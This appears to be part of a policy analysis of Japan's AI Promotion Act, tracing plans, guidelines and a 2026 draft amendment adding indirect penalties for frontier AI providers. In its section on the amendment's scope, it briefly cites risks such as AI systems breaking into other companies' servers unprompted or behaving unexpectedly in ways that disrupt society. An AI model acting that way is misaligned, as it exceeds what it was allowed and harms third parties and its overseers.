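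FPF's own comparison suggests otherwise. A few paragraphs earlier, FPF gives the laws different primary goals. Japan's law aims for growth, the EU's aims to protect rights, health and safety, and South Korea's aims to balance the two. The EU also bans social scoring as unacceptable, which neither Asian law does.

A study by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo offers a better account of the difference. According to KeAi Publishing's October 2026 summary, *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, they think Japan's urgent problem is AI "going unused". The country is short of labour, and the engineers who maintain its ageing industrial computer systems are close to retirement. In the researchers' surveys, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on objective tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding.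 If low use is the problem, Japan's Act differs from the EU's law in purpose as well as in strictness.

The study supports FPF's view that Japanese companies may comply without the threat of fines, but it finds limits that FPF did not discuss. Personal use of generative AI has risen sharply since the Act passed, but the gap between large and small firms in their use of AI has not narrowed. Voluntary compliance is weak protection against rare but very harmful events, and a law devoted to promoting AI may make later regulation harder.

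### Arbitrage or a mark of trust

Because the laws differ so much, FPF thinks companies might engage in regulatory arbitrage by developing AI where the rules are lightest. It also suggests that customers around the world might instead ask for "EU-compliant" AI as a sign of quality. FPF does not say which is more likely.

FPF's table gives a reason to doubt the first. The EU law applies to systems used in the EU wherever their makers are, and the Korean law covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users there. A Tokyo vendor that sells its hiring tool to an employer in Paris has to meet the EU's requirements, so a company can't avoid them by moving its engineers to Japan. It would have to stay out of the European market. Companies are more likely to launch a product in Japan first and in Europe later, or never, than to move their laboratories. Such delays would still hurt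 European customers somewhat, but they would bring Japan little of the investment it wants.

There has been little chance to test the second possibility. Until the high-risk duties apply and the technical standards are ready, no vendor can show that its hiring tool meets the EU's full requirements. Evidence would have to come from buyers outside Europe, for example if Japanese employers began to require EU compliance in their contracts. Meanwhile, as FPF explained in its earlier post, South Korean government agencies must give priority to high-impact AI products that have been assessed for their effects on people's rights. This incentive may matter more to vendors than a reputation for complying with European law, because it can help them win contracts.

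### A regional trend

FPF saw a regional trend away from the EU model and towards innovation-first laws, but it based this on only two countries, and South Korea fits the trend poorly. Park argues that South Korea modelled its less stringent law on the EU's because the ministry wanted to extend its authority into AI and had to win over civil-society groups and progressive lawmakers. ITIF, a Washington think tank, thinks the law's "blunt regulatory mandates" could undermine its support for industry. That fear looks exaggerated while the ministry is holding back from fines, but a law that attracts such criticism is hard to describe as a clear alternative to the EU model.

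Vietnam's general AI law, passed in December 2025 and in force since 1 March 2026, further complicates the comparison. Park groups it with the EU and Korean laws, and puts Japan with India, Singapore and China, which regulate AI sector by sector or adapt existing rules.

Park does see a global movement towards lighter regulation since about 2025. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, the Trump administration tried to stop American states from regulating AI, and the EU proposed simplifying its own rules in November 2025. FPF was right about the direction of the trend but defined its geography too narrowly. By late 2026, the two countries FPF had grouped together were moving in opposite directions, with South Korea softening its law through decrees and guidelines while Japan prepared to add penalties.

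## September 2025 to December 2026: the Act in use and the move to add penalties

The AI Strategic Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025, less than two weeks after the last parts of the Act took effect. Within a year it had drawn up two national plans and a set of guidelines. By then the government had concluded that guidance was not enough for companies that provide the most capable AI.

### The first plan and the guidelines

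FPF expected the AI Basic Plan to bring a wide range of initiatives, some of which might mean more work for companies. The Cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025. The government wanted more people and organisations to use AI, more AI development in Japan, AI that people could trust, and a society better prepared for working with AI. It hoped that 80% of the population would eventually use AI and that private investment would reach about ¥1 trillion. The plan gave ministries many tasks but put no new legal duties on companies.

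Four days earlier, the Headquarters had adopted the guidelines that Article 13 requires. The Cabinet Office, in an outline of the draft, said they were meant to encourage businesses and the public to act voluntarily. The draft took a risk-based approach, in which precautions depend on the likely harm. It asked businesses and research institutes to oversee their use of AI as a whole, make their systems safe enough, keep services running and be open with the people affected. Government bodies were to lead in using AI and account for how they used it, and citizens were to learn enough to use it responsibly.

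The draft also listed fairness as a principle, which the Act does not. FPF's claim that the three laws share such principles therefore fits Japan's guidelines better than it fits the Act.

### The second plan

In June 2026 the government published a draft of a second plan, partly in response to Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had led its developer, Anthropic, to restrict access to it in April. The public had less than a week to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected that officials could not properly gather industry's views in that time, and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the consultation on the Article 13 guidelines.

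The complaint points to a weakness in how Japan practises agile governance. Parliament does not vote on the plans and guidelines that contain the details, so consultation is the main chance for outsiders to object, and few organisations can prepare a careful response in a week.

The Headquarters finalised the draft on 10 July, and the Cabinet approved it the same month. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the government would concentrate public and private investment on AI built for particular fields and on "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The priorities included robotics, work with labour shortages, and defence and cybersecurity.

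The Cabinet Office gave the economic reasons in slides from the same month. Japan's working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about a fifth in 30 years. AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Many short-staffed sectors had hardly started using AI. Only 8.9% of health, care and welfare providers and 12.4% of logistics and transport firms used generative AI, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Panel Presents Draft Vision for 2030* (2026). Nihon Jiji Shimbun is a small news site, not the agency Jiji Press.

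Takaichi also announced a review of the Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She also announced a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models. FPF was therefore right that the plans would bring many initiatives, although most were tasks for the government. The review mattered more to companies than the investment programmes because it could lead to binding duties.

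### Personal data and training data

FPF ended its post by pointing out that data protection law still applied to AI in Japan. On the day of the July Headquarters meeting, parliament passed an amendment to that law, the APPI, that loosened some rules and tightened others.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the APPI, had set out the main changes in January 2026. It proposed that companies should no longer need consent to share personal data, or to collect sensitive data that is already public, if they use the data only to produce statistics. It counted some AI development as producing statistics. It also proposed parental consent for children under 16, stricter rules for facial data and surcharges on companies that profit from serious violations.

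These changes give people less say before a company trains AI on their data, but make it more expensive for the company to misuse the data afterwards. FPF's point still holds for privacy, and the surcharges arguably strengthen it. But the APPI offers little protection against the dangers that worried the government by mid-2026, since an attacker can use AI to break into a power company's network without handling anyone's personal data.

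The government again chose soft law for copyright. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes a draft code that urges operators of generative AI to disclose how they collect training data. Amber V (2026) reports in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that the government had adopted the code by 1 September 2026. Because the code was not binding, many people in Japan doubted that it would work.

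### Inquiries under Article 16

FPF's third claim was that concern for their reputations could make companies comply without fines. An early test came in January 2026, when Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said publicly that the Cabinet Office had asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. X announced restrictions on such images that week. But regulators in several other countries were pressing X at the same time, so the case is weak evidence that a request from Japan can change a company's behaviour.

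Stronger evidence came in November from a working group the government had set up to review the Act. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the group wrote in an outline of its findings that officials had made inquiries under Article 16 but some businesses had not cooperated. The group did not identify the businesses or the inquiries.

Refusing to cooperate was probably a breach of Article 7, yet the group mentioned no consequences for the companies. Fear for their reputation had evidently not been enough to make them answer. The outline left out the companies' names, so FPF could reply that the government had not tried its remedy. But the threat of being named is weak if the government prefers not to name companies even after they refuse to help.

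The group's members had already discussed the article's limits at their first meeting, on 28 October. The minutes, which do not name speakers, record the view that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas and not in others. One member suggested that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another noted that Article 16 concerns cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, and asked whether the government should be able to demand a report when there is only a danger of harm. That power would matter for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the government would need to act before anyone was hurt.

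### From review to draft bill

The formal work began on October 22, when the Chief Cabinet Secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to press ahead with the review and strengthen the AI Safety Institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The working group first met six days later. It has seven members, none of whom represents consumers. George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, is the chairman, and the others are two more professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation.

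Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the first meeting that the debate could no longer be simply about tightening or loosening regulation. At the second, on 11 November, officials presented a draft that probably explains what he meant. The draft divided AI systems by whether they exceeded some level of capability, and risks into a specified group and all others. Officials saw a strong need for hard law only where a highly capable system posed a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026).

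The officials also distinguished companies that provide AI services from those that use them. Criminal law and industry rules already cover much of what users might do wrong, but no such law covers the providers. One member had said in October that industry rules apply close to the point of use, so nothing regulates a model while its developer is still building and experimenting with it.

According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the group circulated its outline on 18 November and the government presented the outline of a draft bill on 27 November. Jiji wrote that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

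### Who would be bound, and for what

The amendment would cover only providers whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and is used to a certain extent by people in Japan. The group wrote that foreign services meeting both conditions should "naturally" be covered. It considered excluding specialised systems whose design makes them low-risk. The news agency Kyodo reported that AI users would be exempt, and the group was wary of putting the same duties on companies that build someone else's model into their own product. A restaurant with a booking chatbot is covered by Article 7 but would therefore probably have no duties under the amendment.

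The group limited the risks to three that had become more prominent since parliament passed the Act: the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, its misuse for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Kyodo reported that providers would have to take precautions such as making their systems refuse to explain hacking methods or how to make biological weapons, and preventing them from breaking into other companies' servers unprompted.

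These duties leave a gap because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where there may be no service provider to refuse a dangerous request. A member of the group raised the problem of open-weight models whose developers are unknown, but the outline contains no clear answer to it.

The group rejected a general law covering all AI risks and called it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use in themselves. It saw no need to change Japan's policy of promoting AI to become more competitive. It argued mainly that existing laws and guidelines can handle most problems, so new rules should cover only unknown risks and harm on an unprecedented scale. A member had also warned in October that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a law applied to them. That is a good argument against a broad law, but it also applies to the narrower rules,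 because a duty to guard against unknown risks is hard to define in advance.

### Indirect penalties

The group proposed what it called "indirect" penalties. A provider would not face punishment for developing dangerous AI or for having poor safeguards. It would face punishment for ignoring the government's attempts to find out about the problem or have it put right. Combining the group's outline with Kyodo's report of the draft bill gives the following sequence:

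| Stage | What the provider must do | Penalty for failing to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Take measures against the specified risks | None directly |
| Reporting | Report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information | Yes |
| Recommendation | Improve measures that the government finds inadequate | None directly, but an order can follow |
| Order | Make the improvements | Yes |

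The outline was inconsistent about the third stage. In one passage the group described penalties for companies that do not follow a recommendation, but in its list of provisions it included penalties only for breaches of orders and reporting duties. Kyodo's report, which puts an order between the recommendation and the penalty, probably reflects the government's intention.

If weak safeguards let a criminal use a chatbot to shut down a hospital's computers, the chatbot's provider would have to report the incident and could face a penalty for not doing so. If officials found the safeguards inadequate, they would recommend better ones, then order the company to adopt them if it did nothing. A company that made the changes at any point before breaching the order would face no penalty for its original safeguards.

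This is more lenient than the EU's approach, under which the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for the breach itself. Japan's approach suits a field in which regulators do not yet know which safeguards work, because a company gets specific instructions before it faces punishment. The reporting duty also addresses the problem the group had found, since a company could no longer ignore an inquiry without consequence. But a provider has little to fear from the amendment until something goes wrong, which is too late in the case of a biological attack. At least one member had suggested emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but the group chose indirect penalties.

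The approach also depends on officials being able to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Without its own technical staff, the government would have to rely heavily on what the companies told it, so the plan to expand the AI Safety Institute may prove as important as the penalties.

### What the companies wanted

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, plus Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from OpenAI and Sakana AI.

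Anthropic went furthest in supporting regulation. It called voluntary efforts by AI developers insufficient and backed clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers. It wanted binding duties to report serious incidents and to produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and the same report, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme, count towards the legal duty.

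Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before releasing a model. It wanted any incident reporting to fit existing rules on cyber incidents and to be limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether its models were open-weight.

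SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, was more concerned about fairness between competitors. It argued that if the rules did not reach services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies in Japan. It also wanted limits on how much confidential information the government could demand.

The companies disagreed most about timing. Under Google's proposal, the government would learn of many dangers only after they had caused damage in Japan, while it could learn of some earlier from Anthropic's regular risk reports. The outline is closer to Google's position because it centres on incidents and requests for information. However, its safety duty would apply before harm occurred. The outline also adopts several requests that would suit most companies, such as consistency with foreign rules, protection for trade secrets and less duplicate paperwork.

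### What remained undecided

By early December 2026 parliament had not passed an amendment, and the government was still turning the outline into a bill. Kyodo reported on 11 November that the government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of the year.

The government had not decided how capable an AI system must be, or how many users in Japan it must have, for the new duties to apply. Officials showed the working group two foreign thresholds based on the computing power used in training: 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. One member objected that the computing power needed for a given level of capability will fall over time, and said Japan should also test what a model can do. Such tests would reflect a model's danger more closely, but companies would find it harder to predict whether the law applied to them.

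The group's outline did not specify the type of penalty or a maximum amount. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections, with a bill due in the 2027 ordinary session of parliament. The reports by Jiji and Kyodo contain none of these figures, so they are best treated as unconfirmed. A fine of that size would be small for OpenAI or Google, and is below the $1 million maximum that officials cited for American state laws such as California's.

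Faisal also reported that the government could publicly name companies that do not follow its recommendations or orders. If the bill includes that power, Japan will have a statutory basis for the "name and shame" mechanism that FPF described in 2025, but the mechanism will add to penalties instead of replacing them.
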